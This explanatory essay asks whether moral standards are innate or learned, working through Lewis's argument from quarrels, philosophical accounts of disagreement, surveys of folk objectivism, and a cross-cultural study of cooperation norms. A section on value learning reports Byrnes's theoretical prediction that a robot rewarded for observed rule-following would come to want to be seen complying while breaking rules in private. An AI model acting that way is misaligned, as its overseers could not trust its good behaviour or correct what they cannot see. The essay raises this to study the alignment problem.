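# Whether shared moral standards are innate or learned from social reinforcement

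## What the dispute is about

When people quarrel, they usually appeal to a rule that they expect the other person to accept. If someone says "That's my seat, I was there first", the person sitting in it nearly always offers an excuse and seldom replies that being first doesn't matter. They might say that the seat looked empty, or that the first person had been gone for half an hour. In *Broadcast Talks*, the writer C. S. Lewis (1942) took this habit as evidence of a moral law that both people know by nature. A rival explanation is that both people learned the rule from adults who praised them for waiting their turn and scolded them for pushing in, and also learned that making an excuse brings less trouble than rejecting the rule.

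The excuse fits either explanation, so the quarrel alone is not evidence for one over the other. The disagreement is also much older than Lewis. In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz traces the belief in an inborn moral sense to Enlightenment writers such as Francis Hutcheson, who defended it in 1725, and argues against the versions that psychologists and biologists hold today.

Lewis, a Fellow of Magdalen College, Oxford, became the best-known popular defender of the idea after an invitation from the BBC. In February 1941 James Welch, its director of religious broadcasting, read one of Lewis's books and wrote to ask whether he would speak on the radio. According to the Christian organisation Probe Ministries, Lewis accepted within days and proposed "the law of nature" as his subject. A chronology published by the Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, dates the first series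 to five Wednesday evenings between 6 August and 3 September 1941, from 7:45 to 8:00. The opening talk was called "Common Decency". The talks came out as a small book in 1942, and in July 1952 Lewis combined them with two later books as *Mere Christianity*.

Lewis described his first BBC series as closer to philosophy than to Christian doctrine. He meant the moral law to be a clue to God's existence, but a reader can accept or reject his claims about human beings without concluding that God exists.

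Lewis's listeners raised rival explanations straight away. Some wrote to ask whether the moral law was simply a herd instinct, and others asked whether it was a social convention taught through education. Lewis devoted the last talk of the series to their objections.

### Origin, spread and truth

The dispute is hard to follow partly because it concerns three questions at once. The first is how people come to have moral standards as they grow up. The second is how many people, in how many societies, hold the same standards. The third is whether the standards are true, or at least whether some are better than others by a measure that does not depend on anyone's approval.

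Lewis took a position on all of them within a few pages. On origin, he agreed with older thinkers that everyone knew the moral law "by nature and didn't need to be taught it". On spread, he held that people all over the earth have the idea that they ought to behave in a certain way. On truth, he compared morality with the multiplication table. Then, answering the letter about education, he conceded that people of course learn decent behaviour from parents and teachers. *Right and Wrong as a Clue to the Meaning of the Universe*, the revised text that opens *Mere Christianity*, adds friends and books. As statements about childhood, "didn't need to be taught it" and "we learn it from parents and teachers" contradict each other. They are consistent only if "by nature" means something weaker, perhaps that people can see the law is right once someone has shown it to them.

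Finding out that a moral standard was taught does not show whether it is true everywhere or only a local convention, because children learn both kinds of thing from the same adults in much the same way. A child who grew up alone on a desert island would not know the multiplication table, as Lewis pointed out, but nobody concludes that people made it up and could have made it different. Children in Britain also learn to keep to the left of the road, and that rule could just as well have been to keep to the right.

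Facts about spread are just as limited. Prinz observes that most cultures have fire, weapons and clothing, and that none of these is likely to be innate. People everywhere face similar problems with similar minds, and they often arrive at similar solutions. Wide agreement is no guarantee of truth either. Three centuries before the broadcasts, people in England put witches to death, and those who approved were wrong about who deserved to die, however many of them there were. (Lewis brought up the witches for a different purpose. He argued that the moral principle had stayed the same and that only the belief in witches had changed.)

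Finally, a moral standard could be true without being widely held or innate. Lewis himself spoke of reformers who understood morality better than their neighbours did. Such a reformer is right while most people around him are wrong, and he could have reasoned his way to the insight or read it in a book rather than been born with it.

Whether moral standards are shared can still be evidence about whether they are innate. If isolated societies all turned out to have the same detailed rule, anyone who thinks children learn their rules from local adults would need to explain why. Prinz says that anyone arguing from shared rules to an inborn morality would have to show that universal moral rules exist, that no plausible explanation without inborn morality accounts for them, and that the inborn mechanisms behind them are specific to morality. He thinks each of these is hard to establish.

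### Norms and moral standards

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and criticize one another for breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts as norms both rules against theft and promise-breaking and rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. Every known culture has norms, though their content varies widely. People maintain norms through sanctions, which are rewards for following a norm or penalties for breaking it. Sanctions range from a word of praise or a disapproving look to ostracism or violence.

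A moral standard is a norm that people treat as binding regardless of local authority or custom. If a government moved all traffic to the other side of the road, drivers would switch sides without feeling guilty. If it announced that betraying one's friends was now acceptable, most people would still think badly of a man who, in an example from Lewis, double-crossed everyone who had been kindest to him.

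Prinz instead uses emotion to distinguish moral norms from other norms. He holds that a person has a moral attitude to an act when they are disposed to feel guilt or shame at doing it and anger, contempt or disgust when someone else does it. On this account, facing the front of a lift is a norm but not a moral one, because hardly anyone feels guilty about facing the back.

The rule that a seat belongs to whoever got there first is hard to classify as either a moral standard or a local convention. It depends on local arrangements, since arriving first gives no claim to a seat in a theatre with numbered tickets. But pushing aside someone with a fair claim seems wrong in the theatre too. Two people arguing over a seat may share a seating custom, a broader standard of fairness, or both, and the custom and the standard may have different origins.

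Social reinforcement is the strengthening or weakening of behaviour by other people's approval, disapproval, reward or punishment. For example, a child who is scolded for snatching a chair does it less often, and a child who gets a smile for offering a chair to a grandmother does it again. Good behaviour often continues when nobody is watching, which would not happen if reinforcement were the only cause. This is explained by internalisation, the change by which a person comes to follow a norm for its own sake, even when unobserved.

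People can internalise a norm and still break it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a diner feels the pull of the rule that one should leave a 20 per cent tip, but keeps the money anyway. The norm counts as internalised because the diner feels this pull even when expecting no penalty. People also make excuses to themselves, with nobody else present. Lewis mentions a slightly shady piece of business about money that one has almost forgotten, and that one excuses because one was hard up. The rival explanation of the quarrel, which begins with praise and scolding, therefore needs something like internalisation to explain how pressure from other people becomes pressure that a person feels alone.

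### What "innate" can mean

The distinction between innate and acquired traits is ancient, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) records a suggestion that the habit of drawing it is part of evolved human psychology. Applied to morality, "innate" has at least three meanings, and a person can think morality is innate in one sense but not in the others.

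Innate content is a specific moral belief or preference that develops without being learned. Prinz compares it to the fear people feel, without being taught, when an object looms towards them. The moral equivalent would be a particular rule that develops in every normal child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists have proposed that norms against incest or against intentionally causing harm are of this kind.

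An innate learning mechanism is an inborn capacity specialised for picking up norms of any kind. Prinz compares this possibility with starlings, which can imitate the songs of many other birds. Starlings are born with an ability that evolved for learning songs, but not with any particular song. He also describes an intermediate case, a fish called the blue-headed wrasse, which can be either male or female depending on circumstances. A morality like that would come in a fixed number of versions, and a child's surroundings would determine which one the child develops.

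The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a detailed model of a starling-type mechanism, developed by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich. The mechanism has two inborn parts. An acquisition mechanism detects behaviour that indicates a norm, infers what the norm is, and passes it to an execution mechanism. The execution mechanism stores the norm, detects when it applies, and produces the motivation to comply with it and to punish people who break it. Every child has the same two parts but gets the stored rules from the surrounding society, which would explain why all societies have norms but the norms differ. In this model, internalisation needs no separate explanation, because people automatically want to follow any stored norm for its own sake.

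Innate reward is an inborn tendency to find something pleasant or unpleasant, which then steers learning. It includes no rules and no special mechanism for learning them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how this could work. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex and starts from random settings. The steering part includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify how it works. The steering part makes pain unpleasant and eating when hungry pleasant, and through the learning part we learn how to act in response.

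In a later essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes adds a social reward to the list. You feel good when someone paying attention to you seems pleased, and bad if she seems displeased. He calls this "Approval Reward" and argues that it also operates when the other person is absent and you only imagine what she would think. If he is right, people would pick up whatever norms their neighbours approve of and take pride in following them even when no one is watching, though none of those norms is innate.

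"Innate or learned?" is a poor question as it stands, because these accounts of morality include both inborn and learned parts. Prinz answers that morality is not innate. In his account, caregivers teach it by punishing a child or withdrawing love, and the child comes to feel bad about the misdeed. This works only if the child already minds losing love. Prinz accepts that some emotions are inborn and denies only that any of them evolved for morality. Byrnes gives a fairly similar account but emphasizes what is inborn. Sripada and Stich propose inborn machinery and learned rules, so they could answer "both". All four could agree that a child learns the rule about seats from other people.

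A mental ability can also be specialised without being inborn. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes notes that many scholars of human evolution believe genetic evolution specialised the mind for handling norms. She proposes instead, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that children begin with general-purpose learning and later acquire from their culture a specialised skill for thinking and talking about rules. Adults who can read similarly have mental equipment devoted to reading, which they acquired from other people.

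### Why the origin matters for a machine

Value learning means building a machine that infers what people value instead of giving it a fixed goal. The approach is appealing because nobody has managed to write down everything people care about, but people show much of it in what they do and say. The origin of human moral standards matters in practice to anyone building such a machine, because the machine will lack whatever people are born with unless it can learn a substitute or the builder supplies one.

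The builder has to supply different things depending on which sense of "innate" is correct. If some moral content is inborn, people may seldom state it, because everyone they talk to already has it, and the machine would have to infer it from hints. If people have a special mechanism for learning norms, a machine without one might need far more examples than a child does, or might learn the wrong rule from the same examples. If the inborn part is a reward, a machine without it could learn exactly what people approve of without any tendency to act on it.

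Reinforcement learning programs adjust their behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Byrnes argues that such a program will have nothing like Approval Reward unless its programmers write it in, and they do not yet know how. He thinks rewarding good conduct is no substitute. If a robot's owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever the robot followed the rules, Byrnes would expect the robot to end up wanting to be noticed following the rules, which is compatible with breaking them in private. This prediction is theoretical and depends on his account of the human brain being roughly right.

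Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are a partial exception because they learn so much by imitating human writing. Byrnes grants that they behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, but he takes no position on whether much more capable models would still behave that way.

A machine that learns only by watching, including one that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's rewards from their choices, may also be unable to tell why someone makes an excuse. In the argument over the seat, the person making the excuse may think the rule is binding but believe this case is an exception, or may care nothing for the rule and want to avoid a row. The words could be the same in both cases, and a machine that guessed wrong would misunderstand what that person thinks he ought to do.

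## Lewis's argument from quarrels

Lewis never set his argument out in steps. The opening chapter of *Right and Wrong as a Clue to the Meaning of the Universe* moves quickly between quarrels, ancient history and the war. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. When people quarrel about how someone has behaved, the accuser appeals to a standard that he expects the other person to know.
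2. The accused person very seldom rejects the standard. He argues that he has not broken it, or that he has a special excuse.
3. Quarrelling means trying to show that the other person is in the wrong, and nobody could sensibly try that unless the two had some agreement about right and wrong.
4. So the two people share a standard.
5. People in general share it too, apart from a few odd individuals.
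6. They know it by nature.
7. So there is a real right and wrong, which is no more a matter of taste than arithmetic is.

To extend his argument from two people in a quarrel to all people, Lewis also relied on the similarity of moral teaching in different civilisations, and on the fact that people in Britain blamed the Nazis.

In *A Formal Analysis of the Logical Form of C.S. Lewis’s Moral Argument*, the critic Jeffery Jay Lowder treats the moral law as an explanation of quarrels, so quarrels can support it without proving it. On his reading, the facts to be explained are that people condemn and defend one another's conduct and that nobody manages to deny the moral law consistently in daily life. Lewis claims that a moral law explains both facts better than a social convention would. Lowder points out that Lewis never discusses how likely a moral law was to begin with. This is a charitable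 reading, because an explanation can be good without being certain. But it makes Lewis's case only as strong as his comparison with rival explanations, and he considered only a few.

### Excuses and broken promises

The argument's opening observations are its strongest part. Someone who says "Come on, you promised" rather than "I wish you would" is giving a reason, and expects it to count with a person who would rather not hear it. Lewis offered no surveys, only remarks his listeners would have heard at home, but few people who have lived with children will doubt him.

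Lewis also noticed that people make excuses only for behaving badly. We blame a bad temper on being tired or hungry but take credit for a good one. Someone with no moral standard would have no reason to treat the two differently.

Still, some people make excuses only to avoid trouble. A driver might tell the police that his speedometer is faulty even though he thinks the speed limit is ridiculous.

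The promise-breaker is harder to explain this way. Lewis describes a man who says he does not believe in a real right and wrong. The man may break his promise to you, but he complains "It's not fair" as soon as you break one to him. He is the one complaining, so he isn't trying to get out of trouble. Lewis saw the same thing in governments that say treaties do not matter and then add that the treaty they want to break was unfair. They would have no reason to add this if treaties really did not matter.

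The man's complaint is good evidence that he still holds the norm he claims to have given up. He might only be holding you to your own rule, but people who say "It's not fair" usually sound too angry for that. We can't learn much from the complaint about where he got the norm, because the people he grew up with could have taught him to expect others to keep their word. Nor does it show that the norm is true, just as a man's refusal to walk through a churchyard at night may show that he believes in ghosts, despite his denials, but not that they exist.

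### The football foul

Lewis compares quarrelling with football to support his claim that it requires agreement. He argues that it would make no sense to say a player had committed a foul without some agreement about the rules of the game. This is true, and two players arguing over a tackle do behave much like his quarrellers. The defender says that he played the ball and hardly ever says that tripping people is acceptable.

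But people invented the rules of football. The Football Association drew up its first set in 1863, the rules have changed many times since, and players learn them from coaches, parents and older children. Players can argue over a tackle without knowing the rules by nature, and a rugby player doesn't commit a foul when he picks up the ball. If moral quarrels are like arguments about fouls, the two people share a rule, but that rule could be local and learned.

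A defender of Lewis could answer that a player who has agreed to a game ought not to cheat at it, and that anyone who complains about cheating is appealing to fairness or to keeping one's word, neither of which the Football Association invented. This argument is better than the one Lewis gave, and it suggests that people feel bound by small, invented rules partly because they accept broader standards. But children may also learn those broader standards from the same adults who teach them the rules.

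The comparison with football also assumes more agreement than a quarrel needs. The accuser only has to expect the other person to accept the standard, and he can be mistaken. A tourist who complains about queue-jumping where nobody queues is making sense and trying to show that someone is in the wrong, even though the person in front of him does not share his rule.

Lewis says that people without any agreement about right and wrong might fight like animals but could not quarrel "in the human sense of the word". This makes his claim that people who quarrel share a standard partly true by definition. Anyone who answers "To hell with your standard" and means it is no longer quarrelling in Lewis's sense, so they do not count as an exception.

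### From two people to everyone

Suppose the two people do share a standard. If they are sitting in the same English railway carriage in 1941, they have probably had similar upbringings, so we can infer little about people in Peru from their agreement. To find out whether people elsewhere agree, we would have to look at their moral codes rather than listen to more English quarrels. Lewis thought those codes were very similar to ours.

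Lewis allowed that an odd individual might not know the moral law, just as a few people are colour-blind or have no ear for a tune. This exception makes his claim hard to test. We can check that a man is colour-blind because he fails to tell apart lights that an instrument shows to be different, but we have no such instrument for right and wrong. If someone disagrees with his neighbours about cruelty, we cannot say that he is failing to perceive the moral law unless we have already assumed that his neighbours are perceiving a real one.

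Lewis also argues from the war that we could not have blamed the Nazis unless they knew at bottom what was right. Without that knowledge, he says, we might still have had to fight them, but could no more have blamed them for what they did than for the colour of their hair. His listeners were unlikely to give up blaming the Nazis. But he has shown at most that blame assumes knowledge, and people sometimes blame others unfairly. Blame may not even assume knowledge, since we blame a driver who did not know that the light was red if he was looking at his phone. And if the Nazis did know that murder was wrong, most of them could have learned it from the parents, teachers and churches they grew up among, which condemned it.

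### Known by nature and taught at home

Lewis's claim that people know the standard by nature is the one that quarrels support least, because anyone old enough to quarrel in words has already had years of praise and scolding. Lewis also seems to contradict himself on this point, first saying that people did not need to be taught the standard and then that they learn it from parents and teachers.

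Some readers give Lewis's first remark its strongest reading. *C. S. Lewis as a moral philosopher*, a sympathetic blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, presents his view as being that our moral norms are "hardwired". The norms themselves would then be innate, and it is hard to see what role parents and teachers would have.

RealClearReligion's *C. S. Lewis* distinguishes self-evident truths from obvious ones, which gives Lewis a better position. A self-evident truth does not rest on any more basic truth, but people may need teaching before they see it. For example, a child has to learn what "whole" and "part" mean before she can see that a whole cake is bigger than a slice of it, but after that she needs no proof. On this charitable reading, "you ought to share with someone who shared with you" is also self-evident. Adults have to explain it to children, but children who understand it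 can see for themselves that it is right.

Lewis's wording leaves some room for the charitable reading. He attributes the view that people "did not need to be taught it" to earlier thinkers, then endorses in his own voice the slightly different claim that the idea of decent behaviour was obvious to everyone. "Obvious" is still too strong for the charitable reading, and RealClearReligion criticises him for obscuring the difference.

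The charitable reading removes the contradiction but leaves Lewis with a much weaker claim about human nature, which requires only an inborn ability to recognise certain truths when someone explains them. Self-evident truths are also difficult to distinguish from thoroughly taught beliefs. A woman whose parents taught her that eating with the left hand is disgusting may also feel that this needs no further reason. Better evidence that a rule is self-evident would be that people raised with a different one accepted it as soon as they understood it, which quarrels between people with the same upbringing cannot show.

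### What else the quarrellers could mean

Lewis thought that the man who says "I was there first" is doing more than expressing annoyance. He concluded that the man is appealing to a law that binds everybody, but there are other possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the man is appealing to his own group's standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, some philosophers, such as Gilbert Harman and David Wong, hold that what makes a moral sentence true can vary with the speaker's culture or social group. This is a form of relativism. On this view, two people from the same group can quarrel as Lewis describes, and one will be wrong by their shared standard. It is less clear what two people from different groups are arguing about if each is correct by his own group's standard.

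A crude form of subjectivism, on which a moral claim only reports the speaker's attitude, has this problem even within a group. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane says eating meat is wrong and Eric says it is permitted. If Jane means only that she disapproves, and Eric means only that he doesn't, both are right and they have nothing to argue about.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson had an answer to this in *Ethics and Language* (1944). He distinguished disagreement in belief, where two people cannot both be right, from disagreement in attitude, where they cannot both have their way. On this view, Jane and Eric disagree in attitude, and each is trying to change the other's. "That's my seat" expresses disapproval and presses the other person to give way. Someone who says that the seat looked empty is trying to soften that disapproval with a fact. This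 can work between people who share no moral law, as long as the fact affects how they feel.

Many philosophers have assumed that people who disagree must have conflicting beliefs. In *It's common sense*, Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2023) tested whether English speakers think so. They described two friends, Buba and Kiki, who both believe that a film and a restaurant would be equally good ways to spend the evening together. Their community despises indecision, so each picks an option arbitrarily. Buba is then willing only to go to a film, and Kiki only to a restaurant. In two studies, the first with 357 participants, people tended to call this a disagreement, although the friends had no conflicting beliefs about which option was better. The result supports Stevenson's use of the word, but the friends' disagreement was not a moral one.

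The philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary and a cannibal arguing about what is good. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) explain in *Disagreement and the Semantics* that Hare reasoned that the two must mean the same thing by "good", since they really disagree. He thought that both use the word to express an attitude rather like a desire, though they disagree about which people are good. If Hare was right, people can share a moral vocabulary without sharing the moral standard that Lewis's argument requires.

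A well-known difficulty for Stevenson and Hare is that people also use moral words without approving or disapproving of anything. Someone who says "If it was wrong to take the seat, I'll apologise" has not expressed disapproval of taking it.

J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher, agreed with Lewis about what the quarrellers mean. In *Ethics* (1977) he argued that ordinary moral claims are attempts to state objective facts, and that they are all false because no such facts exist. On this view, known as error theory, Mackie could accept everything Lewis says about how people quarrel and still reject his conclusion. The accuser and the accused in a seventeenth-century witch trial might have agreed about what witches are and what they deserve, and the accused might have offered an alibi, even though there were no witches. Mackie thought people make the moral error because they internalise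 the pressure of their society's demands and mistake it for something that does not depend on any society.

Error theory is hard to believe, because it implies that "It is wrong to torture a child for fun" is not true, and most people are surer that it is true than they are of any philosophical argument. But the quarrels give no reason to prefer Lewis's view to Mackie's, since we would expect the same quarrels if either view were correct.

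### Whether people think moral questions have one answer

Lewis and Mackie both assumed that ordinary people are objectivists, meaning they think a moral claim can be correct whatever any person or group believes about it. Some philosophers argue that if morality seems objective to nearly everyone, we have some reason to think it is. Pölzler and Wright (2019) call this the presumptive argument in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*. Lewis wanted a firmer conclusion, but his argument depends on the same assumption about ordinary people, which psychologists have been testing for about twenty years.

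The early results favoured Lewis, and *Folk Moral Relativism*, by Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, summarises several of them. Shaun Nichols asked people about two men who disagreed over whether it is okay to hit someone just because you feel like it. About 78 per cent said one man was right and the other wrong, and the rest said there was no fact of the matter. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told participants that someone else in the study disagreed with them. On moral statements, 70 per cent answered that the other person was surely mistaken. When Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues asked children about two girls who disagreed over hitting and kicking, every five- and seven-year-old said only one girl could be right.

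Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that the people in these stories were too alike. Most Americans will agree that January is a winter month until someone mentions Australia. The researchers told 223 students at Baruch College in New York about a man who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. A classmate thinks the act is wrong. A second judge, who thinks it is permissible, is an ordinary student, a member of an Amazonian warrior tribe, or an alien whose main aim is to increase the number of pentagons in the universe. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one judge must be wrong. The average was 5.4 when the second judge was the ordinary student, 4.4 for the tribe member and 3.2 for the alien. A study of 151 students in Singapore found a similar pattern.

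This looks like relativism, but participants may have thought that the tribesman misunderstood the stabbing, perhaps as a ritual to which the victim had agreed. *Folk Moral Objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 615 Americans. The ratings fell in the same way, and so did participants' confidence that the distant judge understood that the victim did not want to be stabbed. The researchers then specified that the victim was innocent and unwilling, and asked 244 other people about this case or a similar one in which a father kills his child. When both judges were American, 82 per cent said that only the judge who condemned the act was correct. The figure was 74 per cent when the other judge came from the tribe and 53 per cent when the other judge was an alien. In a further study, the figure for an alien rose to at least 70 per cent when the alien understood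 that people hate being stabbed.

Sousa and colleagues also found that people's objectivism depends on injustice more than on harm. In one version, a tribesman kills his healthy child because he finds the child ugly, and the tribe sees nothing wrong with it. Ninety-two per cent of those who read this version agreed that the act was wrong independently of any culture's norms. Only 37 per cent said the same when the child had a deadly, contagious disease and was unlikely to survive. This finding helps Lewis's argument, because the quarrels he describes are mostly about unfairness.

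Pölzler and Wright got nearly the opposite result. In *How to Measure Moral Realism* (2018), Thomas Pölzler had listed ten possible faults in such studies, including that many gave an error theorist no suitable answer. So Pölzler and Wright first taught participants the difference between a moral judgment and a claim about what morality is, then offered them a longer list of views. They analysed answers from 117 of the 172 participants. Participants rejected objective moral truth in 77 per cent of answers about morality in general and 89 per cent of answers about particular issues. Most of these answers made moral truth depend on the culture or the individual. Error theory, Mackie's view, accounted for only 4 per cent of answers about morality in general and 9 per cent of those about particular issues.

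Both results are hard to take at face value. Sousa and colleagues asked only about a few brutal acts. Pölzler and Wright usually offered four ways of rejecting objective truth and only two of accepting it. Their survey took 45 minutes on average, and only 35 per cent of their student participants sorted all the practice sentences correctly at the first attempt. However, they report that people in a separate study gave mostly objectivist answers to the same kind of question about science. Their choice of moral issues cannot explain the whole gap either, since only 2 per cent of answers about refusing to hire someone because of race were objectivist.

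Lewis also thought that we all believe in moral progress, and that progress must be towards something real. In *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, Pölzler and colleagues found that most people they asked did not believe in objective moral progress. The same was true in a sample of philosophers and philosophy students.

People's answers may depend partly on how they want to come across. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, had 210 Americans read a survey answer from a man called John. In one version, John said that a moral disagreement can have at most one correct answer, and in the other, that each side can be correct by its own standards. Participants thought the relativist John was more tolerant and empathic, and preferred him as a neighbour or friend. But in a later study, telling people that someone who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate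 them did not change how objectivist their answers were.

Agreement also seems to affect how objective people think a moral issue is. Moss and colleagues describe an experiment by Goodwin and Darley in which people treated a moral issue as more objective after being led to believe that more of their society agreed about it. *Moral objectivism in cross-cultural perspective* reports that the level of agreement in society also affected how objective Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants took a moral statement to be. If people treat a norm as objective partly because everyone around them accepts it, a local norm that every child learns could come to feel like a law of nature.

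Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, tested something closer to Lewis's claim about quarrelling. They asked whether people can see two speakers as disagreeing without thinking that one must be mistaken. They used the stabbing story again, but this time an American overhears someone defending the stabber and contradicts him. Different participants answered different questions, also on a scale from 1 to 7.

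| Question | Defender is American | Defender is from the tribe | Defender is an alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (248 people): at least one must be incorrect | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| First experiment: it was appropriate to say "No" | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Second experiment (521 people): at least one must be incorrect | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Second experiment: the two disagree | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

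People were confident that the American and the alien disagreed, but much less sure that either had to be mistaken. A third experiment, with 299 people, included a dispute about history in which an alien claims that Napoleon used to go into battle on a helicopter. For this dispute, people agreed both that it was appropriate to say "No" and that someone must be incorrect, and the two ratings did not differ significantly.

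The participants may again have thought that the alien misunderstood the stabbing, since Khoo and Knobe did not say that the victim was unwilling. That would less easily explain the smaller gap in the second experiment when both speakers were American. Khoo and Knobe suggest that people who argue about right and wrong are making competing proposals about which norms to accept. If so, the person who says "I was there first" may be asking the other passenger to accept a rule rather than reminding him of one they both know.

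## How far moral standards are shared across societies

A quarrel between two English people can show at most that those two share a standard, so Lewis needed evidence from other societies. In *Mere Christianity* (1952), he claimed that the moralities of different civilisations have never shown "anything like a total difference". He invited readers to compare the moral teaching of the ancient Egyptians, Babylonians, Hindus, Chinese, Greeks and Romans. He said that in a country with a totally different morality, people would admire soldiers for running away in battle, or a man would feel proud of betraying those who had been kind to him. He thought such a country was as hard to imagine as one where two and two made five.

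Lewis admitted that moral standards differ in smaller ways. People have disagreed about whether to be unselfish towards only their own family, their countrymen or everyone, and whether a man may have one wife or four. But he said that nobody has ever admired selfishness, and that every society has told men they must not simply have any woman they liked.

Some of these claims are much easier to refute than others. A society could reverse half of our moral standards without being totally different from us, so "never a total difference" is almost certainly true but uninformative. "Selfishness has never been admired" is more informative, because a single society that admired selfishness would refute it.

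Lewis put his evidence in an appendix to *The Abolition of Man*, a book based on lectures he gave in 1943. The appendix consists of short quotations under eight headings, such as mercy, justice and duties to parents. Under good faith, he quotes a Babylonian text about a man whose mouth is full of yes and whose heart is full of no, and a line of Homer condemning a man who says one thing and hides another in his heart. The resemblance is striking, but Lewis was collecting examples of agreement, and his headings leave no place for texts that disagree. He took many of the quotations from one reference work, the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Ethics*. Most of the quotations come from peoples with a written literature, and they record what poets and sages recommended, which may not be what other people in their societies admired.

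Lewis acknowledged that he was no professional historian, that his list was incomplete, and that universal agreement would not prove the moral law valid. He also thought it arguable that every civilisation had come from another, and all ultimately from a single centre. If so, the Babylonian and Greek examples are not independent evidence.

A fairer test would choose the societies before anyone knew what they believed, and would look for disagreement as hard as for agreement.

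### Witches and mousetraps

When a man asked how England's witch executions fitted the rule of right conduct, Lewis replied that people had stopped believing in witches but still held the same moral principle. He argued that if we thought some of our neighbours had sold themselves to the devil and were using their powers to kill people or drive them mad, we would agree that they deserved death if anyone did. He added that we would not call a man humane for giving up mousetraps if he believed there were no mice in the house.

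Moral disagreements can come from different beliefs about facts, which is a good reply to a careless kind of relativism. Parents who refuse medicine for a sick child may care about the child as much as other parents would, but believe the medicine is poison. We can test whether a disagreement is about facts by asking whether it would disappear if both sides agreed on them.

Some of the disagreement about witches would probably remain even if people agreed that witchcraft was real. Someone who came to believe in it today might still object to the death penalty, to public executions, or to convicting an old woman on the evidence that seventeenth-century courts accepted. These objections concern punishment and fair trials, and do not depend on beliefs about the devil. Lewis's own examples of moral difference are even harder to explain by differing beliefs about facts. A man with four wives and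 a man with one may agree about everything that marriage involves and still disagree about how many wives are permissible.

It is also too easy to assume that people who disagree with us do so because they hold a mistaken belief. Anyone who uses Lewis's reply should show that the people in question held the belief and that it explains what they did. Lewis could show both in the case of witches, at least for the decision to punish them.

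### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, carried out a much more systematic search than Lewis's. They were testing the theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of living and working together. They took these problems from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. For example, two people who want the same thing can avoid a fight if the one who arrived second gives way, which is the rule people appeal to when they say "I was there first".

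The theory predicts that every society will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's property. To test this, Curry and colleagues used 60 societies that anthropologists had already selected, partly at random, from six world regions. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of description, and at least one trained fieldworker had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

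The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of them read every paragraph and picked out 1,426 that seemed relevant. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged those paragraphs independently, and the three settled their differences by discussion. This produced 962 judgments about whether people in a society considered one of the seven behaviours good or bad, and in 961 of them people considered the behaviour good.

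| Behaviour | Approving passages | Societies with such a passage, out of 60 | Agreement between readers before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 214 | 47 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 | 0.47 |
| Reciprocity | 151 | 43 | 0.66 |
| Bravery | 101 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 | 0.56 |
| Dividing disputed goods | 17 | 9 | 0.14 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 | 0.75 |

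In the last column, 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more agreement than chance would produce.

The result supports Lewis on the claims that evidence could have disproved. The two countries he thought unimaginable would have produced passages that praised cowardice or condemned returning a kindness, and the researchers found neither. John Locke seems to have been wrong about these seven behaviours when he wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle is "slighted and condemned" by whole societies somewhere.

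The one exception was Chuuk, a group of islands in the Pacific, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Seven other passages showed people on Chuuk approving of respect for property. Curry and colleagues explain the exception as one kind of cooperation overriding another. Their theory counts a display of dominance as cooperation because it can settle a conflict without a worse fight. This may be correct, but it stretches the word "cooperation" very far. If a thief who shows off his dominance is cooperating, it is hard to say what would count as a counter-example. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the paper, was also unsure what would falsify the theory.

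The 961 approving judgments are also weaker evidence of shared standards than they seem, because the researchers counted approval loosely. They counted a passage as approving if it merely mentioned "property rights" or "family loyalty". Their category of "reciprocity" covered both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises, so a society that demands revenge for an insult and one that demands forgiveness would look alike. Societies often do differ on revenge. In an earlier survey that Curry and colleagues cite, 90 of 168 societies considered revenge by a victim's relatives legitimate, and 38 considered it a moral duty.

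The 60 societies had evidence for an average of 4.4 of the seven values, so the table doesn't show that every society holds all seven. Societies with longer records tended to have evidence for more values, so many of the gaps probably come from what ethnographers happened to write down. Evidence of fairness was rare partly because the researchers counted only cases where people settled or prevented a dispute by dividing something. They left out a good deal of general praise for sharing that the third reader had counted.

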